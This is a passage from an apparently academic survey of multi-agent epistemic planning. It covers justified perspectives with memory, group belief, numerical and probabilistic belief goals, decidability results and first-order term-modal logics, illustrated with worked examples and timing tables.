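These perspective functions still have no memory. In Corridor, a listener may hear a shouted secret and then walk out of earshot, and the functions keep no record that the listener heard it. Hu and colleagues worked around this by making the shout action check every goal formula and record in a flag which ones held at that moment. They call this workaround somewhat inelegant. It also can't produce a belief that was once true but is now out of date.

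### Remembering what was last seen

*Planning with Multi-agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2023) added the missing memory. An agent believes what it sees now and, about anything else, what it last saw, as long as nothing it has seen since contradicts this. The outside function therefore needs the whole history of states $\vec{s} = [s_0,\dots,s_n]$, not just the latest state. The function that returns what an agent sees in a single state is now called the observation function, $O_i$, and the three conditions apply to it. The perspective function $f_i$ takes a history and returns the history that agent $i$ believes took place.

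To work out what Ann believes about a variable $v$, the function finds the last step $t$ at which she saw $v$. If there is none, she has no belief about it. Otherwise it looks up the value with the retrieval rule:

$$R(\vec{s},t,v)=\begin{cases}\text{the latest value of } v \text{ at or before step } t, & \text{if there is one}\\ \text{the earliest value of } v \text{ after step } t, & \text{if there is only a later one}\\ \text{none}, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

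For Ann's own beliefs, this returns what she saw at step $t$. The rest of the rule matters for nested beliefs, because Ben may have watched Ann look at something he couldn't see, so he has to assume some value for what she saw.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin in a box. Only someone who is peeking can see the coin, but everyone can see who is peeking. The goal is that the coin shows tails, Ben believes that it shows tails, Ann believes that it shows heads, and Ben believes that Ann believes it shows heads. With Ann and Ben as the two agents, the plan has four steps.

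| Step | What happens | Coin | Ann believes | Ben believes | Ben believes that Ann believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has looked | heads | no view | no view | no view |
| 1 | Ann peeks | heads | heads | no view | no view |
| 2 | Ann steps back | heads | heads | no view | no view |
| 3 | Ben peeks | heads | heads | heads | heads |
| 4 | The coin flips | tails | heads | tails | heads |

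The last column uses the second line of the rule. Ben last saw Ann looking at step 1, when he didn't know which side was up. The function searches forward through his history for the first value he had after that, which is the heads he saw at step 3. He assumes the coin hadn't changed in between. When the coin flips at step 4, Ann isn't looking, so his belief about her belief stays the same.

If the coin had flipped before Ben looked, the rule would have made him believe that Ann had seen tails. Hu and colleagues accept that no rule can suit every case. They considered searching forward first, taking the value nearest in time, and letting agents forget after a while.

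The same calculation handles the eavesdropper, a case mA\* couldn't describe. Suppose Cara phones from the shop, comes home unnoticed and listens at the kitchen door while Ann tells Ben the news. In Ann's history Cara is still at the shop, so the history that Ann attributes to Cara doesn't contain the news, although Cara's own history does. The modeller needs only a rule that people at the door can hear, and doesn't have to describe overhearing as a separate event.

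A query about whether Cara believes the news returns 1 if she does, 0 if she believes the opposite and ½ if she has no view. Both 0 and ½ satisfy Ann's goal that Cara not believe it, so the planner must test that the value is not 1.

In Hu and colleagues' later version of the model (2024), agents also stop believing that something is where they remember it if they look there and would have seen it. For example, if Cara remembers leaving her purse on the hall table but doesn't see it when she walks through the hall, she stops believing it is there. Without such evidence, agents assume that things they can't see stay as they were. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (2026) relaxes this assumption for things that change by themselves.

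### Why deep nesting is cheap and searching is not

Evaluating $B_bB_ap$ means computing Ben's history from the real one, then Ann's history from Ben's, and checking $p$ at the end. Each further belief operator adds one pass over a history of the same length. With $V$ variables, a history of $L$ states and nesting depth $d$, the work grows at most in proportion to $d\,V^2L^3$. Going from depth 1 to depth 3 triples this limit. In Corridor with seven agents, the same change multiplies the number of translated facts by 85.

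The table compares the times, in seconds, for both versions of the approach and for Muise and colleagues' translation. The 2022 planner handles only knowledge, and the 2023 planner handles belief.

| Version | Problem | Agents | Depth | Goals | Perspectives | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Corridor | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.008 | 11.13 |
| 2022 | Corridor | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.003 | 29.54 |
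| 2022 | Grapevine | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.269 | 228.1 |
| 2022 | Grapevine | 8 | 3 | 8 | 0.466 | over 600 |
| 2023 | Corridor | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2023 | Corridor | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1,348.8 |
| 2023 | Corridor | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | no result |
| 2023 | Grapevine | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | Grapevine | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5,707.9 | 9.7 |
| 2023 | Grapevine | 8 | 2 | 4 | over 6,000 | 329.2 |

The 2022 comparison isn't quite fair, because the translation can represent false beliefs and the 2022 planner, which did far better, can't. The 2023 comparison doesn't have this problem, and its results are mixed. In Corridor the perspective planner takes under a second at any depth. In Grapevine it is faster on one of the three problems in the table and far slower on the other two.

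On the Grapevine problem with four agents and four goals, the 2023 planner spent 5,477.5 of its 5,707.9 seconds on calls to the outside function that checks beliefs. Agents can share a secret only if they believe it, so the planner had to check beliefs every time it considered such an action. It called the function more than a million times, at about five milliseconds a call. It generated 220,022 states, compared with 130 for the translation's planner.

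Hu and colleagues blame their search method, plain breadth-first search, and say they wanted to test the model of belief, not the search. This is a fair defence, but a better search may be hard to build. Most heuristics for classical planning rely on a description of each action's effects, and here the effects on belief are hidden inside a program. The 2022 planner's search copes with this by favouring states that contain new values, but when agents have memory, a state no longer determines what they believe. In the coin example, the world at step 2 is identical to the world at step 0, but Ann now has a belief about the coin, so a planner that discarded step 2 as a repeat would never find the plan. Hu and colleagues suggest that planning over histories may need new search algorithms.

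### What a group believes

Perspective functions make common knowledge easy to compute. The external function keeps only the variables that everyone in the group sees, then only those that everyone sees within that smaller state, repeating until no more variables drop out. This takes at most as many rounds as there are variables.

Common belief is harder because people can remember different values for the same variable, so there may be no shared value to keep. The group justified perspectives method, introduced in a 2024 paper, collects histories instead. It starts with the history each member believes, then repeatedly adds the histories that members attribute to one another until no new ones appear. The group has a common belief in a statement if the statement is true at the end of every collected history.

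In the earlier example of the number in a box, the collection stops growing within three rounds and contains three histories. The number is 1 or 2 at the end of each history, so the two agents commonly believe that the number is below 3.

In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of variables and the length of the history. The experiments never took more than five rounds, and no collection held more than 14 histories. In one set of problems, which used Grapevine, four agents start in the same room and only $a$'s secret matters.

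| Goal | Steps in plan | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The group commonly believes the secret | 1 | 0.13 |
| Everyone believes it, but not as a common belief | 4 | 11.12 |
| Everyone believes that everyone believes it, but still not as a common belief | 6 | 151.92 |
| $b$ believes that the group commonly believes it is false, while $a$, $c$ and $d$ commonly believe it is true | 3 | 5.91 |
| $b$ and $c$ commonly believe that the group commonly believes it is false, while $a$ and $d$ commonly believe it is true | 4 | 40.72 |

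The last two goals resemble Ann's problem on a larger scale, because part of the group must be wrong about what the whole group believes. In one three-step plan for deceiving $b$, $a$ lies to the whole room, $b$ moves next door, and $a$ then tells the others the truth. To deceive $c$ as well, the plan needs one more step, in which $c$ also leaves before $a$ tells the truth.

For distributed belief, the model pools what the members have seen and uses the most recent observation when observations conflict. If Ann saw Cara's car outside at noon and Ben saw at one o'clock that it had gone, their distributed belief is that it has gone. Other definitions usually have to rank the agents or their beliefs to settle such conflicts. Hu and colleagues had no other planner to compare these results with, so the solving times show only that small problems are feasible.

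### One remembered value or none

A perspective gives each variable one value or leaves it blank. Suppose Ann tells Ben that she is moving to Oslo or Lisbon. Ben's perspective can list her destination as Oslo, as Lisbon or as blank, and it would also be blank if he had never heard of the move. The outside function can check a goal that contains "or", but it can't store "Oslo or Lisbon" as something Ben has learned.

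A modeller can get round this by giving each possibility its own variable. Hu and colleagues do this for the muddy children puzzle, with one variable for each possible number of muddy children. Each time the father asks and nobody answers, one of these variables disappears from the children's perspectives. But if every possible world gets its own variable, the state becomes as large as a Kripke model, and the method loses its speed.

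The restriction also makes agents certain when they should be in doubt. In another of the 2023 coin problems, Ann and Ben both look and see heads. Ben steps back, and the coin flips while Ann is still looking, so she believes tails. She steps back, and Ben looks again and sees tails. He knows that Ann went on looking after he had stopped, but he can't tell whether the coin flipped before or after she left, so he ought to be unsure what she believes. The retrieval rule instead takes the last value he had seen by the time she stopped looking, so he believes that she believes heads. The planner returns this sequence as a valid way to give him that belief, but a real person in Ben's position might well be unsure, and then the plan would fail.

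Hearing something has to count as seeing it. When an agent shares a secret in Grapevine, the action records where this happened, and everyone there then "sees" the secret. Lying works the same way, except that the action sets the secret to false. The secret's variable therefore represents the latest thing anyone said about it, not whether it is true. Read literally, the published rule makes liars believe their own lies, because they are in the room and "see" the false value too. Cohen and Perrault noticed the same fault in their CONVINCE operator in 1979.

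Listeners in these problems also accept whatever they hear, since an observation always overrides a memory. A modeller who wants Ben to doubt Ann has to use separate variables for what is true and what Ann said, and write a rule for when Ben infers the first from the second.

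## Goals about numerical beliefs

Before she moves abroad, Ann wants to sell her bicycle to Ben. He will pay a fair price only if he believes that it is worth at least 40 euros, so she adds that belief to her goals. She still wants him to believe that she is leaving, but she would now settle for his being 80% sure. The 40 is part of what Ben believes, whereas the 80% measures how strongly he believes an ordinary yes-or-no fact. If $v$ is the value of the bicycle in euros, $p$ is still "Ann is leaving" and $P_b$ is the probability that Ben gives to a statement, the two goals are

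$$B_b(v \ge 40) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_b(p) \ge 0.8.$$

A goal can also combine them, as in $P_b(v \ge 40) \ge 0.8$.

### One atom for every value

Propositional logic has no numbers, so the simplest way to state a belief about a quantity is to give each possible value its own atom. For whole euros from 0 to 100, that makes 101 atoms, with $p_{57}$ standing for "the bicycle is worth 57 euros". "Worth at least 40" then becomes

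$$p_{40} \vee p_{41} \vee \dots \vee p_{100},$$

which has 61 alternatives. Muise and colleagues' translation can't put this inside a belief, because its literals contain no "or". A modeller can get round the problem by listing what Ben must rule out. If he takes it for granted that the bicycle has exactly one of the 101 values, believing "at least 40" amounts to believing that the value isn't 0, isn't 1 and so on up to 39, and that takes 40 separate literals. But then any action that convinces Ben of one value also has to convince him that the other 100 are wrong.

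Using an atom for each threshold is tidier. If $q_{40}$ means "the bicycle is worth at least 40 euros", the goal is the single literal $B_bq_{40}$. But when Ben learns that the bicycle is worth 57 euros, he still has to accept the thresholds from 1 to 57 and reject the 43 above them.

With value atoms, three agents and beliefs nested two deep, the translation produces at most 202 × 43 = 8,686 facts, compared with 86 for a single secret. Prices in cents would need 10,001 atoms and up to 860,086 facts.

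Goals that compare two people's estimates need more alternatives. Suppose Ann wants Ben to put a higher value on the bicycle than Cara does. With value atoms, the goal needs an alternative for each of the 5,050 pairs of values in which Ben's is higher. Threshold atoms cut this to 100, because Ben only has to think the bicycle reaches some threshold that Cara thinks it doesn't. They help less if Ann wants Ben's estimate to be closer to the true value than Cara's, because that goal depends on three numbers, which can combine in 1,030,301 ways.

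The values of a quantity that can take any real value, such as a distance or an angle, can't be listed, because there is always another value between any two. A modeller could divide the range into bands, but "below 40" and "40 or more" aren't enough for Ann's goal. Suppose new brakes add 5.50 euros to the bicycle's value. If the planner has stored only "below 40", it can't determine whether the brakes will raise the value to 40 or more. It needs a further band from 34.50 to 40, and each further repair that Ann could combine with the brakes requires more bands.

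### What numbers cost without beliefs

A planner can instead store the value itself as a numerical variable, which actions can set, raise or lower. This makes planning harder even in problems without beliefs. As *WORKSWORLD* (2026) explains, numbers make planning semi-decidable in the worst case, so a program may run forever if no plan exists, as it may in epistemic planning. A finite set of states also limits how long the shortest plan can be, and numbers remove that limit.

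Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that numerical planning is undecidable in general. His proof uses abacus programs, which are simple programs with a few registers, each holding a whole number. An instruction can add one to a register, or subtract one if the register isn't zero, and then go to another line. Each register becomes a numerical variable, each instruction becomes an action, and ordinary facts record which line comes next. The goal is to reach the last line, so a plan exists exactly when the program halts, and no method can decide that for every program. According to *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025), numerical planning is still undecidable even if every condition involves only one numerical variable and every effect adds a constant.

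Researchers have since found almost exactly which cases of simple numerical planning, in which actions add constants and conditions are linear inequalities, are decidable. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) settled the last of these cases in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*.

| What the problem contains | Plan existence | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| One numerical variable | decidable | Helmert, 2002 |
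| Two numerical variables and nothing else | decidable | Helal and Lakemeyer |
| Two numerical variables and one yes-or-no fact | undecidable | Gnad and colleagues, 2023 |
| Three numerical variables | undecidable | Helmert, 2002 |

Planning is already awkward with two numerical variables. Suppose a trader can buy bicycles only until the first sale. Buying adds one to the stock, and selling takes one from the stock and adds one to the number sold. The trader can start with any number of purchases, so there are infinitely many states, and a planner that examines them one by one will search forever if the goal is impossible, such as a stock below zero. Helal and Lakemeyer's algorithm divides the plane of possible values into regions where the same actions are available, four in a problem like this. Within a region, it treats an endless, evenly spaced row of states, such as a stock of 0, 1,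 2 and so on with nothing sold, as a single item. They prove that the search always ends.

*Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* finds other decidable cases by limiting how the numerical variables depend on one another, but its methods can't handle circular dependencies.

These restrictions leave little room for social planning. The value of Ann's bicycle, Ben's estimate of it and Cara's estimate are already three numbers, and Ben's belief about Cara's estimate would be a fourth. The most practical restriction is to limit the range of every number. If every amount is a whole number of euros from 0 to 100, there are finitely many states, so the search must end. The list of 101 atoms relied on the same assumption, but with a numerical variable nobody has to write the list.

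### Numerical variables and outside functions

Hu and colleagues wrote the 2019 version of their perspective planner in Functional STRIPS, a planning language whose variables can have numerical values and whose conditions can call an outside program. The bicycle's value is therefore a single variable. To check whether Ben knows that it is at least 40, the outside program looks up the variable in Ben's perspective and compares it with 40. Comparing his estimate with Cara's takes one more look-up, however many values the bicycle could have.

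The modeller can also define new relations. One such relation takes three locations and returns whether the first is farther from the second than from the third. On the 41 by 41 grid used in the test problems, three locations can combine in about 4.75 billion ways, but the outside function that computes the relation needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

An agent in this model sees whether a relation holds only if it sees every variable in the relation. This rule is too strict for some comparisons. If Ben gets full marks in a test, he knows that Cara's score isn't higher than his, even if he hasn't seen hers, but under the rule he doesn't. Bounds are also hard to represent, because a perspective can't store "more than 40", just as it can't store "Oslo or Lisbon". If Ann tells Ben only that she has turned down an offer of 40 euros, the modeller needs a separate variable for the lowest figure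 that Ben still thinks possible, and rules for updating it.

### Cameras in the plane

Real-valued quantities sometimes reduce to finitely many cases without rounding. *Big Brother Logic* (Gasquet, Goranko and Schwarzentruber, 2014) models agents as surveillance cameras in a plane. Each camera has a fixed position and viewing angle but can turn freely, so it can point in infinitely many directions. It sees every camera within its field of view and where each one is pointing. The cameras are transparent, and they all know one another's positions.

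A camera knows whatever would be true no matter how the cameras it can't see were turned. If camera $a$ sees camera $b$, then $a$ knows whether $b$ sees $c$, even if $a$ can't see $c$, because $a$ knows where $c$ is. If $e$ stands on the line between $c$ and $d$, then $a$ also knows that any camera with a viewing angle under 180 degrees that sees both $c$ and $d$ sees $e$, even if $a$ can't see that camera.

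Finitely many cases are enough because, as a camera turns through a full circle, what it sees changes only when one of the two edges of its field of view passes another camera. If there are $k$ cameras, each edge passes $k-1$ others, so the camera has at most $2k-2$ different views. With five cameras, each has at most eight views, so there are at most $8^5 = 32{,}768$ combinations. Two arrangements that give every camera the same view make the same formulas true, so a program doesn't need the angles once it has worked out the views.

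The language has an operator for "camera $a$ can turn so that $\varphi$ holds", so it can express small planning problems. For example, one formula means that $a$ and $b$ can both turn so that, by pooling what they know, they can tell whether $c$ sees $e$. Deciding whether such a formula is true of a given set of cameras is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, and adding common knowledge does not change this. Somebody installing the cameras would want to know whether any placement would make the formula true, which is also PSPACE-complete to decide. With polygonal obstacles, the check stays in PSPACE, but Gasquet and colleagues leave the exact complexity open for cameras that can move.

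Bands failed for the price of the bicycle because repairs add up, but they work here because a camera can turn to any direction in a single action. The planner never has to add one small turn to another, so it doesn't need to track where within a band the camera is pointing.

Hu and colleagues made a planning problem from the cameras, letting one of them move as well as turn. The moving camera starts at (5, 5), facing north-east, and a fixed camera at (15, 15) faces south-west. Each can see 90 degrees. Three objects stand at (1, 1), (10, 10) and (19, 19), and a camera learns an object's value by seeing it. The planning software didn't support real numbers, so the coordinates are whole numbers from −20 to 20 and the angles are whole degrees. That makes 41 × 41 × 360 = 605,160 states.

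| Goal | Steps in plan | States generated | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moving camera knows the value at (1, 1) | 2 | 115 | 0.009 |
| Both cameras have common knowledge of the values at (1, 1) and (10, 10) | 2 | 115 | 0.050 |
| The moving camera knows the value at (1, 1), and the fixed one doesn't know that it does | 8 | 59,260 | 8.4 |
| The fixed camera knows the value at (19, 19) | no plan exists | 605,160 | 78.2 |

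The third goal is the closest to Ann's. The moving camera travels to just outside the other camera's field of view, then turns to look back at the object. The last goal would require the fixed camera to see something behind itself, and the planner had to check every state to establish that this is impossible.

As in Corridor, checking nested knowledge takes little computation here. The search takes much more because of the precision of the numbers. Using steps of half a unit for coordinates and half a degree for angles would give about 4.7 million states, nearly eight times as many. The planner therefore solves the problem on a grid, whereas Gasquet and colleagues' method is exact but covers only cameras that stay in one place.

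### Values that change by themselves

In the camera problem, nothing changes unless the planner acts, but many quantities people have beliefs about, such as prices, temperatures and the position of a bus, change on their own. Hu, Li and Xu model these in *Beyond Static Assumptions* with what they call predictive justified perspectives, in which an agent uses its past observations of a variable to extrapolate its present value. Because the model works out each agent's beliefs from a history, it can also extrapolate inside nested beliefs, for example to find what Ann thinks Ben would predict.

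In the Grapevine example, the secret is a number that changes over time. After a lie, one listener predicts a value of 7.33, while an agent who wasn't in the room still predicts 10. To see how these predictions could arise, suppose the number goes up by 2 at each step, and Ben and Cara have both heard it as 4 and then 6. They both expect 8 next and 10 after that. Cara leaves the room. The number is now 8, but Ann tells Ben that it is 6. If Ben fits a straight line to 4, 6 and 6 by least squares, it rises by 1 at each step, so he predicts 7.33 for the next one. Cara hasn't heard the lie, so she still predicts 10.

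Ben ends up with a number that Ann never mentioned, so a planner can't just have her state the figure it wants him to believe. If Ann says $c$ at the third step, the fitted line predicts

$$\frac{4c - 2}{3}$$

for the fourth. To make Ben predict 6, she has to say 5. The outside function does this arithmetic, and the planner only has to search for a statement that gives the right result.

Hu, Li and Xu tested the model on nine problems, which took between 0.11 and about 222 seconds. The problems were small and there was no other planner to compare the times with, so the tests show that the method runs but not how far it will scale. The modeller also has to specify in advance what pattern each variable follows. An agent that expects a straight line will fit one to any readings, even if the number goes up and down. A person who had heard 4 and 6 and expected 8 might be suspicious on hearing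 6 again, but the modelled agent would treat the difference as noise.

### Degrees of belief

In the planners described so far, each agent either believes that a quantity has a definite value or has no belief about it. Real buyers are usually less certain. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 70% chance that the bicycle is worth 30 euros and a 30% chance that it is a collector's model worth 80. On average he expects it to be worth 45 euros, but he is only 30% sure that it is worth at least 40. Whether Ann has reached her goal depends on which of these figures Ben bases his offer on.

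Logicians express degrees of belief with threshold operators. Write $K_i^{\theta}\varphi$ for "agent $i$ gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least $\theta$". Despite the letter $K$, $\varphi$ needn't be true. The models are like Kripke models, except that each agent has a probability for every set of worlds instead of arrows. To check $K_b^{0.8}p$, a program adds up the probability that Ben gives to the worlds where $p$ is true and compares the total with 0.8. The operators can nest, so Ann's original goal has a version with degrees:

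$$K_b^{0.8}p \;\wedge\; \neg K_c^{0.5}p \;\wedge\; K_c^{0.9}\neg K_b^{0.5}p$$

Ben is at least 80% sure that she is leaving, Cara is less than 50% sure, and Cara is at least 90% sure that Ben is less than 50% sure.

With the goal stated this way, some plans that an all-or-nothing logic rejects can succeed. When Ann took Ben into the kitchen, the plan failed because Cara could no longer rule out that he had heard the news. But if Cara thinks there is only a 5% chance that he did, the last part of the new goal still holds.

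Degrees of belief also make it riskier to leave people to draw their own conclusions. If Ben is only 80% sure of $p$ and 80% sure of $p \to q$, he may be just 60% sure of $q$, because his doubts about the two premises can add up. To make him 80% sure of $q$, a planner has to make him more confident of the premises or state $q$ outright.

Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, adds an operator for quantities. $Kv_i^{\eta}(t)$ means that agent $i$ gives some single value of $t$ a probability of at least $\eta$. In Wang's example, an agent trying to work out a private detail, such as someone's income bracket, gives three candidate values probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. At a threshold of 0.6, the agent has settled on one value, which may be wrong. If the probabilities are instead 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, no value reaches the threshold. A threshold of 0.35 would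 let two of these values pass, so for quantities Wang allows only thresholds above one half, where at most one value can pass. For statements, any threshold from 0 to 1 is allowed.

This operator is useful for stating goals about secrecy. If $t$ is the city that Ann is moving to, $\neg Kv_c^{0.6}(t)$ means that Cara is not 60% sure of any one city. Ann doesn't have to list the cities or choose a wrong guess for Cara to make. But the operator can't express "at least 40", because Wang's language can express that two quantities are equal but not that one is larger. A modeller would need to make "the bicycle is worth at least 40 euros" an atom and apply the ordinary threshold operator to it. The logic also has no actions, so although it can express Ann's goal precisely, it can't be used to work out how a remark would change anyone's probabilities.

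### Planning with probabilities

The standard tool for changing probabilities is Bayes' rule. Suppose Ben thinks that Ann would mention packing with probability 0.9 if she were leaving and 0.2 if she weren't. If he starts out 50% sure that she is leaving, hearing the remark makes him

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 82\%$$

sure, which is enough for Ann's goal. If he starts at 30%, he reaches only 66%, and she needs more evidence. Showing him her contract, if he finds it equally telling and independent of the remark, would take him to 90%. So a plan may need several actions that all support the same belief, where an agent who accepts whatever it hears would need only one.

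A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a planning problem in which the planner can't see the state directly. The planner gives each possible state a probability, updates these probabilities after every observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this to interactive POMDPs, in which the unseen state also includes models of the other agents. A model of Cara contains her probabilities and what she wants. Ann doesn't know which model of Cara is right, so she gives each one a probability.

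To predict what Cara will do, Ann's planner solves Cara's planning problem under each model it has of her, so each predicted action has a reason. A model of Cara may itself contain models of Ben, and the nesting stops at a fixed level where an agent treats everyone else as part of the environment. Ann's actions can change Cara's beliefs only by changing what Cara observes, after which Cara updates her probabilities. This fits persuasion better than an action that inserts a belief directly. Planning this way also takes a lot of computation, because a planner that considers $M$ models at each level and reasons $l$ levels deep has to solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

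An interactive POMDP uses a reward instead of a goal. The reward usually depends only on the physical state, but the definition allows it to depend on the other agents' models too. Ann could therefore gain 10 points if Ben ends up at least 80% sure and lose 50 if Cara becomes suspicious. Suppose the kitchen plan always convinces Ben but makes Cara suspicious 30% of the time. Sending Cara for milk convinces Ben 70% of the time, because she may refuse to go, and makes her suspicious 5% of the time. The kitchen plan then averages 10 − 15 = −5 points and the milk plan 7 − 2.5 = 4.5, so the planner sends Cara for milk. If the penalty for suspicion were only 10 points, the kitchen plan would average 7 points and the milk plan 6.5, so the planner would choose the kitchen plan despite the greater risk of suspicion.

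## Goals over an unlimited number of objects or agents

Once Ann has moved out, her flat will be empty, and she doesn't want any burglar to find out. Her earlier goals were about named people, but she has no list of burglars. Propositional logic can express goals only about agents and objects that the modeller has listed beforehand, and most epistemic planners still depend on such lists. For example, the planner in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* starts from a fixed set of agents and a fixed set of fluents.

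### "Everyone" and "someone" without a list

Ann also wants all 40 of her neighbours to believe that she is leaving, so that none of them calls the police when strangers carry out her furniture. First-order logic has variables, which can stand for any agent or object, and the quantifiers $\forall$ ("for all") and $\exists$ ("there is"). If a variable can also index a belief operator, and $x$ ranges over the neighbours, Ann's goal is $\forall x\,B_x p$. Propositional logic needs a separate belief for each neighbour:

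$$B_1p \wedge B_2p \wedge \dots \wedge B_{40}p$$

The goal "some neighbour believes it" uses the same list with "or" in place of "and". Nested quantifiers multiply the length. If every neighbour should believe that some neighbour has a spare key, the propositional goal contains 40 beliefs with 40 alternatives each, or 1,600 atoms. Muise and colleagues' translation can't put those alternatives inside a belief. The modeller also has to rewrite every such goal when a 41st neighbour moves in.

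The goal about burglars has no propositional version at all. In first-order terms it is

$$\forall x\,(\text{Burglar}(x) \to \neg B_x\,\text{Empty}).$$

A propositional formula is finite, so it mentions only finitely many agents. If we add a burglar whom the formula doesn't mention and who believes that the flat is empty, the formula stays true but Ann's goal fails. A planner that can't tell how many burglars there are has this problem even though their number is finite. The operator for shared belief, $E_G$, doesn't solve it, because the modeller has to fix the members of the group $G$ in advance.

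### Believing that some door is unlocked

Ann has left the bicycle for Ben in one of the storage rooms in her cellar. Write $U(x)$ for "room $x$ is unlocked". Two goals sound almost alike:

$$B_b\,\exists x\,U(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists x\,B_b\,U(x).$$

One goal is that Ben believes some room is unlocked. Another is that there is a particular room that Ben believes is unlocked. Philosophers call the first kind of belief *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Suppose Ben considers two worlds possible, one where only room 3 is unlocked and one where only room 7 is. Each world has an unlocked room, so the first goal holds, but no room is unlocked in both, so the second doesn't.

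Ann can achieve the first goal by telling Ben that she has left a room unlocked. She could do this even if she didn't know which room it was, because her sister had put the bicycle away and never told her. To achieve the second goal, Ann's plan has to single out a room. She can tell Ben the number, after finding it out if necessary, or send him down to try the handles.

The second goal is the one that helps Ben fetch the bicycle. In *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues require a good plan to give the agent enough information at every step to know what to do next. The plan "open the unlocked room" fails this test if Ben doesn't know which room is unlocked.

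The order of strength reverses when Ann wants to keep a secret. Anyone who believes that room 7 is unlocked also believes that some room is. So if Cara doesn't believe that there is an unlocked room, she doesn't believe of any particular room that it is unlocked. But she can believe that some room is unlocked without having a belief about which one. Ann should choose the stronger goal, $\neg B_c\,\exists x\,U(x)$, because someone who knows that one of 40 rooms is unlocked can try all of them.

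### Belief operators with variables

Occhipinti Liberman, Achen and Rendsvig (2020), in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning*, extended dynamic epistemic logic so that it can express such goals. A term is a name or a variable, and in their logic any term that refers to an agent can index a knowledge operator:

$$\varphi ::= r(t_1,\dots,t_n) \mid \neg\varphi \mid (\varphi\wedge\varphi) \mid K_t\varphi \mid \forall x\,\varphi$$

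Here $r$ is a relation, such as "is in", and the $t$'s are terms. The variables range over a domain that contains both agents and objects, and each agent has its own arrows between worlds. The results don't depend on the arrows having any particular properties, so a modeller can also read $K_t$ as belief. For example, the paper includes the formula $\exists x\,K_x\,\exists y\,\text{blocks\_door}(y)$, which means some agent knows that something is blocking the door.

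Names can refer to different things in different worlds, so an agent can be unsure who or what a name refers to. Occhipinti Liberman and colleagues show how this affects a plan. A monitor and two administrators look after two machines. Each machine has an everyday name, "box" or "ball", and a serial number. Everyone knows the everyday names, but only the first administrator knows which serial number belongs to which machine. The monitor can see that the box is malfunctioning. An administrator may reboot a machine after learning that some machine is malfunctioning, but the command requires a serial number. The goal is that some agent knows that nothing is malfunctioning:

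$$\exists x\,K_x\,\forall y\,\neg\text{Malfunction}(y)$$

The shortest plan has two steps. The monitor reports that the box is malfunctioning, and the first administrator reboots it. If the second administrator does the work, the plan needs three steps, because she has to reboot both machines to be sure. The goal doesn't mention either administrator, so the planner can choose the better-informed one.

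Axiom 4, which says that people know what they know, can also fail when people are uncertain who a name refers to. Suppose Ann's will appoints Ben as her executor, but nobody has told him. Ben knows that Ann is abroad, so "the executor knows that Ann is abroad" is true. But Ben doesn't know that the executor knows it, because for all he knows the executor is somebody else. The axiom still holds in the form $\forall x\,(K_x\varphi \to K_xK_x\varphi)$, because a variable refers to the same person in every world.

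### One schema for many actions

Variables also make actions shorter to describe. In classical planning, a modeller writes a single schema, such as "stack block $x$ on block $y$", and the planner fills in the names. With $n$ names, a schema with $k$ variables replaces up to $n^k$ separate actions, because each variable can take any of the $n$ names. The number is smaller when some combinations make no sense. For example, a block can't go on top of itself, so 50 blocks give $50^2 - 50 = 2{,}450$ stacking actions.

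Standard event models need many more actions because each model specifies who hears the announcement. In one of Occhipinti Liberman and colleagues' test domains, an agent in one of several rooms announces the colour of a box. Ten possible speakers, four rooms, five boxes and three colours give 600 combinations. Any subset of the other nine agents might be listening, so there are $600 \times 2^9 = 307{,}200$ event models.

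A single schema with four variables works for any number of agents, wherever they are standing. It attaches a condition to the arrow from "the announcement happens" to "nothing happens", so it doesn't need to list the listeners. The arrow exists for any agent who is neither in the speaker's room nor next door, and the planner checks this condition for each agent when it applies the action.

A schema shortens the description of the actions but doesn't necessarily shorten the search. Occhipinti Liberman and colleagues define the available actions in a planning problem as all the instances of its schemas, so the planner still has 600 announcements to consider. They suggest that planners could leave some variables open for as long as possible. For example, Ann's plan might start with "send $x$ out for milk", and the planner would choose $x$ only after working out who else had to be out of the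 room.

### What stays decidable with finitely many agents

The domain in these planning problems is finite, so a planner could replace every quantifier with a long "and" or "or", and the complexity results resemble those for propositional logic. *Decidability Results in First-Order Epistemic Planning*, by Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig, proves that plan existence is undecidable in general. The problem is decidable for a single agent under the usual S5 model of knowledge, and for any finite number of agents if no precondition refers to what anyone knows.

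The logic doesn't limit the number of agents or objects. If both numbers are fixed, a program can always decide whether a formula is true in every model, and so whether a goal contradicts itself. If only the number of agents is fixed, a program can still do this for formulas that refer only to agents, but not for formulas in general. If neither number is fixed, the question is undecidable.

### Unlimited objects that a finite automaton can describe

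*On the Role of Postconditions in Dynamic First-Order Epistemic Logic* (Neyrand and Pinchinat, 2022) allows infinitely many objects, provided that finite automata can describe the facts about them. A finite automaton is a program with a fixed amount of memory that reads a string one symbol at a time, then accepts or rejects it. Suppose Ann's cellar has an endless row of storage rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An automaton can recognise the even-numbered rooms by checking the last digit. Another can read two numbers side by side and check whether the second comes right after the first. A few automata can therefore describe infinitely many rooms. Achim Blumensath and Erich Grädel showed in 2000 that a program can answer any first-order question about a structure described this way.

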